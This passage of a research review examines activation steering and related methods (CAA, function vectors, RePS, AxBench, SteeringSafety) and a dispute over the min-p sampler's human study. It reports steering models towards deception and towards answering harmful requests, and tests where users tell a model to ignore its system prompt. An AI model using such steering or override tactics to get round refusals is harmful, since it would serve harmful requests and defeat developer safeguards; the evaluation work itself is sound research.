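In all of these tests, the model chooses between two answers, whereas users mostly read text that it writes. In 2024, Pres, Ruis and colleagues argued that evaluations of steering lacked consistency and specificity. Bas and Novak (2025) reported in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that CAA was less effective than earlier papers had found once they tested it more rigorously.

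Raj tested settings that worked on two-option questions by having the same four models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, without being told which answers came from a steered model.

| Behaviour | Steered towards less | Unsteered | Steered towards more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
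| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose when Raj steered towards it and fell when Raj steered against it. Refusal fell when steered against but didn't rise when steered towards. Hallucination rose slightly in both cases, which looks more like general disruption than control. Each score is based on fewer than 100 answers, so the smaller differences could be noise. Raj also chose the steering strengths on two-option questions, and other strengths might suit free text better. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one answer in each hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. The scores therefore slightly understate how often steering goes wrong.

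Building vectors from free text avoids some of this mismatch. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) did this for 36 writing preferences in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer everyday questions with and without each style, and averaged the activations over every token of the answers. They then tuned the layer and strength for each style, requiring the text to be coherent.

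Formal and informal tone, bullet points, rhetorical questions and step-by-step structure were among the ten easiest styles to steer toward in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the ten hardest. Subbiah and colleagues think steering works best for styles that are common in these models' writing and affect the whole text. A rhyme matters mostly at the end of a line, but the vector pushes equally on every word. Results for some styles depended on the model. Emojis worked well in Qwen, and onomatopoeia worked well in Llama.

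Subbiah and colleagues found that many vectors had quite different effects when the models summarised documents or wrote emails. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly, while the style of a tweet came through more strongly. They changed the judge and the scoring scale as well as the task, so we can't tell from their results whether a vector failed to transfer or the judges disagreed.

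Users may also want several behaviours at once. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two vectors on the original questions, each style's score fell by an average of 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. Methods that kept each vector's tuned strength often made the text incoherent. Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text coherent but weakened each style. Much of this weakening comes from the averaging itself. If *n* vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their average has length 1/√*n* and pushes only 1/*n* as far in each direction. With four vectors, each style gets a quarter of the push and the whole intervention is half as strong. A higher strength would restore the styles, but it could also make the text incoherent.

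Bas and Novak tested a wider range of targets, applying 50 vectors to Llama 3.1 8B. An AI judge scored how strongly the steered answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100. The average was 90.8 for personality traits, 71.3 for misaligned behaviours such as deception, 67.1 for stock characters such as pirates, and 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie. They suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the biographical knowledge that an impersonation needs. But in their experiment on steering strength, stock characters reached higher peak scores than personality traits, which isn't fully consistent with these averages. Expression of a trait usually rose at low strengths and then fell, so a category's score depends heavily on the strength used.

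### Function vectors and task vectors

Function vectors and task vectors are meant to carry a task instead of a behaviour. They are intended to replace the solved examples that people put in a prompt to get a model to do a task, such as naming capital cities.

To build a function vector, researchers average the outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts with examples and add the averages together. They select the heads whose average outputs do most to restore the right answer when the examples in a prompt are scrambled. They then add the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. A task vector is the activation at one layer from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation at that layer in the new prompt. One formula covers both:

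new activations = αa + λ*v*

For a function vector α is 1, and for a task vector α is 0 and λ is 1.

Da Silva and colleagues, who also retested DoLa, tried these vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. For each pairing of model and task, they compared the model's accuracy with steering to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of pairings in which steering reached at least the stated fraction of the five-example accuracy.

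| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a wide search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With the original settings, function vectors recovered half of the accuracy in fewer than half of the pairings. Searching over layer, strength and number of heads helped a lot, but the results are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues reported the best score from many combinations (about 2,000 for a model with 32 layers) on only 50 test items. Even with this search, steering fell short of 90% recovery in almost half of the pairings.

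The search also casts doubt on the idea that a few attention heads are enough to represent a task. On the capital-cities task, function vectors had no effect on Mistral 7B v0.3 until they included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and they kept improving up to 512. Instruction-tuned and other post-trained models responded better than base models to function vectors but worse to task vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters that Da Silva and colleagues tested them on. They found no architectural difference that explained the failures.

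These results may still be compatible with Tan and colleagues' view that the dataset matters more than the model, because the two studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues compared how behaviours ranked in two models, while Da Silva and colleagues measured how much accuracy steering recovered in many models. Behaviours could rank similarly in every model and still respond much more weakly to steering in some. The failures on word tasks are also only indirect evidence about CAA, because those tasks differ from behaviours such as sycophancy.

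### What predicts whether a vector will work?

Braun and colleagues found two warning signs that could help developers predict which vectors will be unreliable. Both appear in the activations used to build a vector.

Low agreement between the pairs is one sign that a steering vector may work poorly. Braun and colleagues measured agreement as the mean cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. Sets of questions with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved in the wrong direction.

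The other is poor separation. They measured how far each activation lies along the line between the average matching and non-matching activations, and calculated

*d*′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two groups' means along the line and σ₊ and σ₋ their standard deviations. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, *d*′ is 4, and a cutoff halfway between the means would misclassify about 2% of activations from bell-shaped groups. If the standard deviations are 2, *d*′ is 1, and the cutoff would misclassify 31%. A higher *d*′ also went with larger and more reliable effects.

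Bas and Novak seem to contradict this. Across their 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with the steered model's trait score (*r* = −0.045). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong correlation but not a weak one.

The two studies don't measure the same thing. Size and agreement can vary independently, because large differences that point in conflicting directions still cancel out. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3. If every difference has the same length ℓ, and θᵢ is the angle between difference *i* and the vector, the dot product of the vector with itself gives

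|*v*|² = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ |*v*| cos θᵢ, so |*v*| = ℓ × (mean cosine similarity)

The length of the average difference (the steering vector) therefore reflects how well the individual differences agree, unlike their average length. In Braun's thesis, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Their lengths varied little within a set of questions, so these ratios imply mean cosine similarities with the steering vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

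Whether the findings conflict depends on which length Bas and Novak used, and their paper is unclear about this. It first describes the predictor as a mean difference in activations, then as a difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples. The second would not measure activations. The outcomes also differ, because Braun and colleagues measured how far steering moved an answer, while Bas and Novak used the final trait score, which can be high because the model already behaved that way before steering.

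Braun and colleagues used the same λ for every behaviour, so a vector that was short because of poor agreement also steered the model more weakly. This accounts for part of the link between agreement and the size of the effect. The link between agreement and answers shifting the wrong way is better evidence, because weaker steering should shrink a shift without reversing it.

Agreement may also be a sign of steerability without causing it. Braun reports that adding instructions or solved examples to the training prompts raised the agreement between pairs, but the resulting vectors steered no better. An instruction that appears in every positive prompt adds a similar difference to every pair, whether or not that difference captures the behaviour. The measure may still be useful for comparing behaviours with the same kind of prompt, but Braun and colleagues tested it on only one model.

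In the thesis, Braun also found directions that fully separated the two groups of activations, even for less steerable behaviours. But Braun fitted the directions to 1,000 activations with 4,096 components each, and a linear classifier can almost always separate so few points in so many dimensions, whatever their labels. The separation therefore doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours clearly.

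### Does the direction of the vector matter?

Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations will alter its answers, so a steering effect needs a matched control. Raj used three kinds, with 20 vectors of each kind for every one of the 109 settings:

- Random vectors had the same length as the real one.
- Label-shuffled vectors came from the same pairs of answers, but Raj swapped the matching and non-matching answer in each pair with a probability of one half, then rescaled the result to the same length.
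- Disruption-matched vectors were random vectors at a strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. This follows SteerCheck, a 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues on auditing steering.

The table gives the average gain in the probability of the intended answer. The last column gives the share of settings in which the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled vectors.

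| Model | Real vector | Random | Label-shuffled | Disruption-matched | Beat shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.168 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.088 | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 53.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.081 | 0.000 | −0.011 | 0.001 | 79.2% |

The averages near zero are weak evidence that the control vectors have little effect. A random or shuffled vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the gains and losses would largely cancel even if every such vector had a big effect. Comparing the real vector with the spread of the controls is more informative. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the random vectors in 96% of the 109 settings, of the disruption-matched vectors in 84%, and of the shuffled vectors in 72%. A vector no different from the controls would do so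 in less than 10% of settings.

Shuffled vectors are a particularly strict control because random swaps rarely balance exactly, so some of the real direction remains and rescaling magnifies it. That may be why Llama 3.1's real vectors beat them in only about half of the settings. Overall, Raj's results are strong evidence that the direction matters in all four models, at least for two-option questions.

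Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, got a mixed result with function vectors. They gave a Llama model scrambled examples of English-to-Spanish translation and a Qwen model scrambled examples of past tenses, then tested whether a function vector could restore the right answer. On their scale, 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

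In Llama, the right function vector scored 0.82, and four other vectors of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but the other three scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Two of those three are weak controls, because Shih and colleagues built them from the difference between correct and scrambled prompts, which contains information about the task. The third was a function vector for a different task, and it should have scored lower than the right one.

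Shih and colleagues conclude that specificity depends on the model, but they tested only one task in each model, so the difference could come from the task. It could also come from steering strength, since Qwen's vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on correct and scrambled prompts, compared with 26 times for Llama's. In Raj's tests, a different Qwen model responded much more to real CAA vectors than to random ones, so the problem doesn't seem to affect every Qwen model or every kind of vector.

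When Shih and colleagues shortened the function vectors to the size of that natural difference, the vectors' effect almost disappeared, falling to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Copying in the correct prompt's activations at only the chosen layer also did almost nothing. The full-length vectors therefore don't seem to work by recreating the model's state when it performs the task normally. Shih and colleagues also kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the vectors' effect did not reverse to match and still partly favoured the old labels.

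## Does steering beat a good prompt, and what does it cost?

Raj's controls show that a steering vector's direction matters, but users can often get the same behaviour by asking for it. A prompt works on closed models because it needs no access to activations, and it requires no search for the right layer and strength. Even a real steering effect is therefore of little practical use if a prompt achieves more, or achieves as much with less damage to the rest of the answer. In most direct comparisons, prompts have done better than vectors made without gradient training. However, some trained forms of steering match or beat prompts on particular tests, and a vector can be harder for a user to override than a prompt.

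### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They steered each model at two layers and used 500 concepts for each layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to answer an ordinary request while working the concept into its answer. An AI judge then rated the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the request (R) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

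score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Both an excellent answer that leaves out the concept and incoherent text that is full of the concept score 0.

For each steering method and concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five requests, then scored the best strength on five other requests. For the prompt baseline, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the request without tuning it. The table averages each model's scores across the two layers.

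| Method | Gradient training | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Yes | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Yes | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | No | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | For the autoencoder only | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small additions to its weights, while LoReFT trains small edits to the activations. ReFT-r1 trains a single steering direction. DiffMean gets its steering vector by subtracting one average of activations from another, as CAA does. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many labelled directions, one of which is used as the steering vector.

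The prompt scored almost four times as high as DiffMean, the tested method most similar to CAA. It also beat ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues had invented, so the ranking went against their interest. DiffMean was among the best methods on a separate task, detecting whether a text contains a concept. But a direction that works well for detecting a concept can still be poor for steering, since a linear probe was about as good as DiffMean at detection and scored only 0.098 for steering.

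AxBench may favour prompts because its concepts are mostly topics or kinds of wording that an instruction can name. A disposition such as sycophancy is harder to put into words. The low scores also depend partly on how well Wu, Arora and colleagues set up each method. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this result. It used labelled examples to select and name the sparse autoencoder's directions, and the autoencoder then scored close to LoRA. That would rank sparse autoencoders much higher, but LoRA still scored far below the prompt.

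### Better vectors, trained on preferences

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tried to close the gap with a training method called RePS. Each training example pairs an answer that contains the concept with an ordinary answer to the same request. RePS trains the vector so that adding it makes the model favour the answer with the concept, and removing its direction from the activations makes the model favour the ordinary one. The loss is

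loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ is the logistic function. Δ⁺ is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token minus the other answer's when the vector is added, and Δ⁻ is the same difference when its direction is removed. RePS gives the preferred answer extra weight if the original model finds it unlikely.

| Test | DiffMean | RePS vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.297 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
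| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.322 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.158 | 0.624 | 1.072 |
| Gemma-3-12B | not tested | 1.230 | 1.486 |
| Gemma-3-27B | not tested | 1.269 | 1.547 |

The RePS vector beat the prompt in one of the six tests. In four of the others it reached 82% or 83% of the prompt's score, and at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B only 58%. (The Gemma-3 tests used fewer concepts and allowed longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with the rest.)

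Much of the improvement came from careful training rather than the use of preferences. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained one vector only to imitate the answers containing the concept, and it scored 0.788 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. A vector trained with much the same aim had scored 0.024 in AxBench. For the new version, the researchers varied the steering strength during training and tried 72 configurations.

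One steering method has since outscored prompting on AxBench. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte trained an intervention called A-PSR to reproduce the changes that a steering prompt makes to a model's activations. It scored higher than the prompt itself on both sets of concepts they tested. It did so by expressing the concept more strongly, but on the 2-billion-parameter model its answers became noticeably less relevant. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a newer method that beat every other steering method in the comparison but still lost to prompting on AxBench. It did beat prompting on the TruthfulQA, BIG5 and Emotion benchmarks with all three models tested, though so far only its inventors have reported this.

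### How the vectors for Gemini lost their lead

At Google DeepMind, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful with steering vectors, and in 2025 they published what Turner called a largely negative result. CAA had worked on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested that it didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5, so they trained their vectors by gradient descent, using a variant of DPO called BiDPO. BiDPO trains each vector so that adding it makes the right answer more likely relative to a wrong one, and subtracting it does the reverse. Because the vectors are trained, this is a borderline case of a training-free method.

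The researchers trained on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and tested on different ones. As baselines, they either put the same 256 questions and answers into the prompt as examples or used them to train a LoRA.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Flash, first version | Second version of Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained vector | +16 points | 75% → 92.6% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 74.6% → 78.8% | 95% |
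| LoRA | +17.8 points | at least 95% |

On the first version, the vector raised the score about four times as much as the examples did. It also seemed to improve open-ended answers, which an AI judge preferred to the unsteered model's in 56.6% of comparisons. An internal client at Google strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt.

Then a moderate upgrade of Gemini reversed nearly all of these results. The vector's gain grew slightly, to 17.6 points, but the new models were much better at learning from examples in a prompt, so the examples now beat the vector. Free answers got slightly worse with steering, and the client now strongly preferred the system prompt. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version had been unusually poor at learning from examples, which had made the baseline too easy to beat.

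Some of the early evidence was also wrong. An error that reversed the answer labels had made a vector trained on TruthfulQA seem to help on HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up answers. Turner and Kurzeja also came to see both benchmarks as poor multiple-choice tests. They suspected that the vector only made the model look for simple patterns in TruthfulQA's answers, and Namjoo et al. and Chandak et al. have since shown that such patterns exist. The same doubt applies to the winning baselines, because a model could also learn those patterns from prompt examples or LoRA training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about raising TruthfulQA scores than about making models truthful.

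Steering can still use less compute per request than a prompt. Adding a vector takes almost none, while a model has to process 256 examples each time unless it can reuse the earlier computation. The difference nearly disappears when the prompt is an instruction of a sentence or two.

### Favourable results on honesty

A 2026 project reported much better results with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had the model respond to each of 50 scenarios under both an honest and a malicious system prompt. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations from the two sets of answers and used its weights as the steering direction. Besides ordinary steering, which adds the same vector at every token, they tried correcting only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary.

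Let *u* be the honesty direction, scaled to length 1, and let *p* be the position of the activations **a** along it. If *p* is below the boundary *m*, one version moves the activations to a target *t* on the honest side:

new activations = a + (*t* − *p*)*u*

If *u* is (1, 0), *m* is 2 and *t* is 4, an activation of (1, 5) becomes (4, 5), while (3, 5) stays the same. Another version reflects activations across the boundary, so those close to it hardly move.

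The researchers measured honesty on MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure models to lie about facts they can otherwise state correctly. They measured loss of quality on AlpacaEval by the steered model's length-controlled win rate against the unsteered model, where 50% would mean no loss.

| Method | Honesty on MASK | Win rate against the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 50% |
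| Same vector at every token | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Move to a target | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Reflect across the boundary | 75.5% | about 42% |

The best honesty score came with a severe loss of quality on ordinary requests. Reflection scored less than six points lower on honesty and avoided most of the quality loss, so it looks like the better choice. The honesty gain also appeared on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. The vector worked on a copy of Llama that fine-tuning on risky financial data had made broadly misaligned, raising its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%. However, these gains are relative to an unsteered model, so an instruction to be honest, or a LoRA trained on the same 50 scenarios, might have done as well.

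*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) compares steering with prompts. Its steering method is a small add-on to the model's weights, trained by gradient descent, so it is not training-free. Clark trained it on 800 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they called the model honest or dishonest, then tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas. The main score rewards answers that switch in the intended direction. It penalises switches in the wrong direction and changes on 40 control questions about topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours.

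On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for a prompt written by a language model, 4.5 for a simple "you are honest" prompt, and 0 for an ordinary steering vector. Clark's headline figure of a 6.9-fold improvement uses the simple prompt as the baseline. The improvement over the model-written prompt is 2.4-fold.

AntiPaSTO also changed the answers to 47.0% of the control questions, compared with 13.4% for the simple prompt. After subtracting changes in the wrong direction, it changed 28.0% of the honesty answers as intended, compared with 8.7% for the simple prompt. AntiPaSTO had a larger effect, but its ratio of useful to stray changes was about the same as the simple prompt's. It beat the better prompt on five of six values, but its results varied widely between training runs, with an average score of 12.8 and a standard deviation of 15.1 for friendliness. Models above 4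 billion parameters needed extra tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B never scored above 9.4.

### When a model doesn't follow the prompt

Steering might be most useful when instructions fail. Clark tested this in OLMo-3-7B-Think. Telling the model to be honest and telling it to be dishonest both shifted its answers on the honesty dilemmas the same way, to a log-odds of −0.4. AntiPaSTO moved them in opposite directions, to 0.6 and −0.2. Clark calls this evidence preliminary. AntiPaSTO's effect was also not specific to honesty, because switching between its two settings moved the honesty answers by 0.8 but moved the answers to control questions about arithmetic by 1.0 and about arbitrary preferences by 1.6.

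Wu, Yu and colleagues have stronger evidence from a task in which the model must avoid a concept. When users cooperated, a system prompt forbidding the concept worked better than a RePS vector applied in reverse, scoring 1.258 to the vector's 1.031 on Gemma-3-27B. They then ran a test in which users told the model to ignore its system prompt, with 20 rules that software could mostly check without an AI judge. The prompt's score fell to 0.427 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.275 on Gemma-3-27B, while the vector scored 0.870 and 0.734.

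This advantage for steering is plausible, because a user's message can countermand an instruction but can't switch off a vector. It also suggests the opposite of the Gemini result. Better instruction-following makes both the developer's prompt and the user's attempt to cancel it more effective. The vector didn't always outperform the prompt, though. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the prompt's 0.561. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message also worked about as well as the vector against a different attack, which fills the context with examples of the rule being broken.

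Developers can also combine steering with a prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, models followed instructions more accurately with both than with the prompt alone, although some models' text became less coherent.

### Side effects on other abilities and on safety

Stronger steering usually does more damage. Wu, Arora and colleagues found that every steering method they tested made answers less relevant to the request as its strength increased. In the Llama 3.3 project, the model steered by adding the same vector at every token won 9% of comparisons with the unsteered model at a strength of 4 and 3% at a strength of 5.

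In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of 23 steering methods on the two Gemma-2 models, without promoting a method of their own. They tested for eleven possible side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness, and changes in social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. They then averaged the losses, each as a fraction of the measure's full range.

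They confirmed that A-PSR beats the prompt on AxBench's score. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the concept rating by 1.30 on the two-point scale, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt while doing less damage. This held under more than 99% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, and under roughly 90% when a few measures dominated. A-PSR still suits anyone who wants a stronger effect and will accept more damage.

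Yang and colleagues built the interventions in English, then also tested them on Gemma-2-2B with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The first three columns of numbers show changes on English requests, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the gain in AxBench's overall score remained in the other languages.

| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Gain kept |
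|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | +1.08 | −0.30 | −0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 | 92% |
| RePS vector | +0.92 | −0.48 | −0.17 | 57% |
| DiffMean | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 | 46% |

Steering with the RePS vector made the concept appear about as strongly as prompting did, but reduced relevance four times as much. DiffMean had the weakest effect and the largest loss of fluency. With both vectors, the concept appeared almost as strongly in the other languages, but relevance and fluency fell much further.

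Safety can suffer too. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models towards answering harmful requests, towards less hallucination and towards less bias, using five methods that included CAA. They measured side effects as the root mean square change on all the datasets they weren't targeting:

entanglement = √( (1/*n*) Σ (steered score − original score)² )

If three other scores change by 0, +2 and −10 points, entanglement is 5.9. The measure counts improvements as well as losses. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation changed most, deteriorating by 76% in the worst case.

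Steering worked well for making models answer harmful requests, at least with the two best methods. Reducing hallucination was harder. Siu and colleagues divided the improvement on the target by the entanglement, and with hallucination as the target, this ratio was below 1 for 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model. For four of those 13 it was negative, meaning hallucination got worse. Steering against hallucination also shifted political views, to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the target usually reduced side effects. In one exception, Llama 3.1 8B became less prone to hallucination but more willing to answer harmful requests and more openly biased.

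Raj asked how strongly CAA can steer a model within a fixed limit on lost ability. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj looked for the setting that steered the model most strongly while being unlikely to lose more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. A setting passed if it still steered the model and stayed within the limit on new questions.

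| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable setting | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still steered the model, so the failures came almost entirely from lost ability. But the test was strict enough to fail a setting that did no overall harm. For example, if steering corrected 2.5% of answers and made another 2.5% wrong, the margin of error with 1,500 questions would be about 1.1 points, which is above the limit.

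Settings chosen under the 3-point limit could still harm other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.24 points, though Raj used only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text as steering got stronger.

This seems to conflict with the stable reasoning that Siu and colleagues found, but their reasoning tests were multiple-choice. GSM8K requires a worked solution, in which one bad step can make the answer wrong. Turner and Kurzeja saw a similar pattern in the first version of Gemini 1.5. Some of their vectors preserved scores on a range of multiple-choice tests, but steering lowered the model's MMLU score when it reasoned step by step before answering.

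## Do human raters see the gains?

Nearly all the scores for steering and the other training-free methods come from AI judges or from tests that software can mark. Human ratings are a useful check, but researchers use them in two different ways. Some test whether people and an AI judge give the same answers similar scores, and others test whether people prefer the changed model's answers to the unchanged model's. Similar scores don't show that people prefer the changed model, because people could agree perfectly with a judge about how often an answer mentions fishing and still dislike having fishing in every answer.

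Human studies can also go wrong, as a dispute over a decoding method called min-p shows.

### A human study with a third of its scores missing

Min-p is a token sampling method and not strictly an alignment method. Its cut-off rule is the plausibility constraint without any contrast. In the image-description tests, that constraint produced much of the gain researchers had credited to contrastive decoding, so it matters whether people notice a benefit from the constraint alone.

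Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), claiming that it made text both better and more varied than the usual samplers did, especially at high temperatures. Basic sampling uses only a temperature and discards no tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches *p*. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, which selected it for a talk.

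*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence without proposing a sampler of its own. In the original human study, 53 participants had scored the quality and diversity of text written at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, with a "high" and a "low" diversity setting at each. Nguyen and colleagues described a comparison of min-p with top-p and reported that min-p scored consistently higher in all settings. But a third of the scores in their data were for basic sampling, which their paper didn't mention.

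Schaeffer and colleagues then ran 12 one-sided *t*-tests on the high-diversity scores. Each tested whether min-p beat one baseline on one measure at one temperature. The table gives the *p*-values.

| Comparison | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, against basic sampling | 0.370 | 0.260 | 0.001 |
| Quality, against top-p | 0.023 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
| Diversity, against basic sampling | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
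| Diversity, against top-p | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

Five of the 12 p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. Running 12 tests makes it more likely that at least one falls below it by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Only one result, for quality against basic sampling at temperature 3, is below the corrected threshold of about 0.004.

Nguyen and colleagues had reached a stronger conclusion by pooling every setting into a single test, which shows whether min-p scored higher on average but not whether it did so consistently. The pooled data also included a weak baseline in the low-diversity setting, where top-p ran with *p* at 0.1. At that value, top-p discards every other token whenever the most probable one has a probability of at least 10%, so the text is close to greedy decoding's output.

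The corrected tests refute "consistently", but they don't show that min-p does nothing. Its average was higher in all 12 comparisons, and five p-values were below 0.05, when chance alone would produce 0.6 on average. The tests aren't independent, since they share participants and reuse the same min-p scores, and Bonferroni is a strict correction. A small average advantage over top-p would fit these data.

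The omitted scores for basic sampling, which has no cut-off, make min-p's advantage over top-p less meaningful. Two of min-p's three significant wins over top-p came at temperature 1, where raters liked text from basic sampling about as much as text from min-p. Readers who saw only the comparison with top-p couldn't have known this.

Participants also wrote down which sampler they preferred. Nguyen and colleagues reported that participants frequently found min-p's text more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and colleagues classified the comments and found that more participants explicitly preferred basic sampling than min-p, while min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p. Classifying comments involves judgment, and the critics did it themselves, but they published their labels so others could check them.

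### The reply and the second human study

Schaeffer and colleagues report that the min-p team publicly confirmed leaving out the basic-sampling scores. The team described the low-diversity settings as "quite experimental" and told its critics to concentrate on the high-diversity ones. It added the missing scores to a table in the final version of its paper but didn't revise the conclusions to match.

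A second human study used new participants. Each participant read one complete story instead of three short paragraphs, had 45 minutes instead of 30, and scored the text with a different rubric. The two top-p settings changed from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.95, which removed the weak baseline of 0.1.

A less visible change was to the order of operations. In the first study, the software applied the cut-off and then the temperature. In the second, it applied the temperature first. Dividing the logits by a temperature *T* raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/*T*. If *c* is the cut-off fraction, a token now survives when

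(p(*x*) / p_top)^(1/*T*) ≥ *c*, which is the same as p(*x*) / p_top ≥ *c*^*T*

With *c* at 0.1, the software keeps tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the top token at temperature 1, a hundredth as likely at temperature 2, and a thousandth as likely at temperature 3. The second study tested a much looser version of min-p at high temperatures, so it isn't a strict repeat of the first.

Min-p beat both baselines in some conditions, such as the high-diversity setting at temperature 2 and the low-diversity setting at temperature 3. But in both cases, people rated min-p's text lower for quality and diversity than at the next lower temperature. Someone who wants the best text would therefore choose a lower temperature, where min-p had no clear advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data are weak evidence of a benefit for people who must use a high temperature. They also found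 an apparent error in the new results, where one of min-p's average scores is printed as 7.80 but is 5.80 when calculated from the published data.

### Giving every sampler the same amount of tuning

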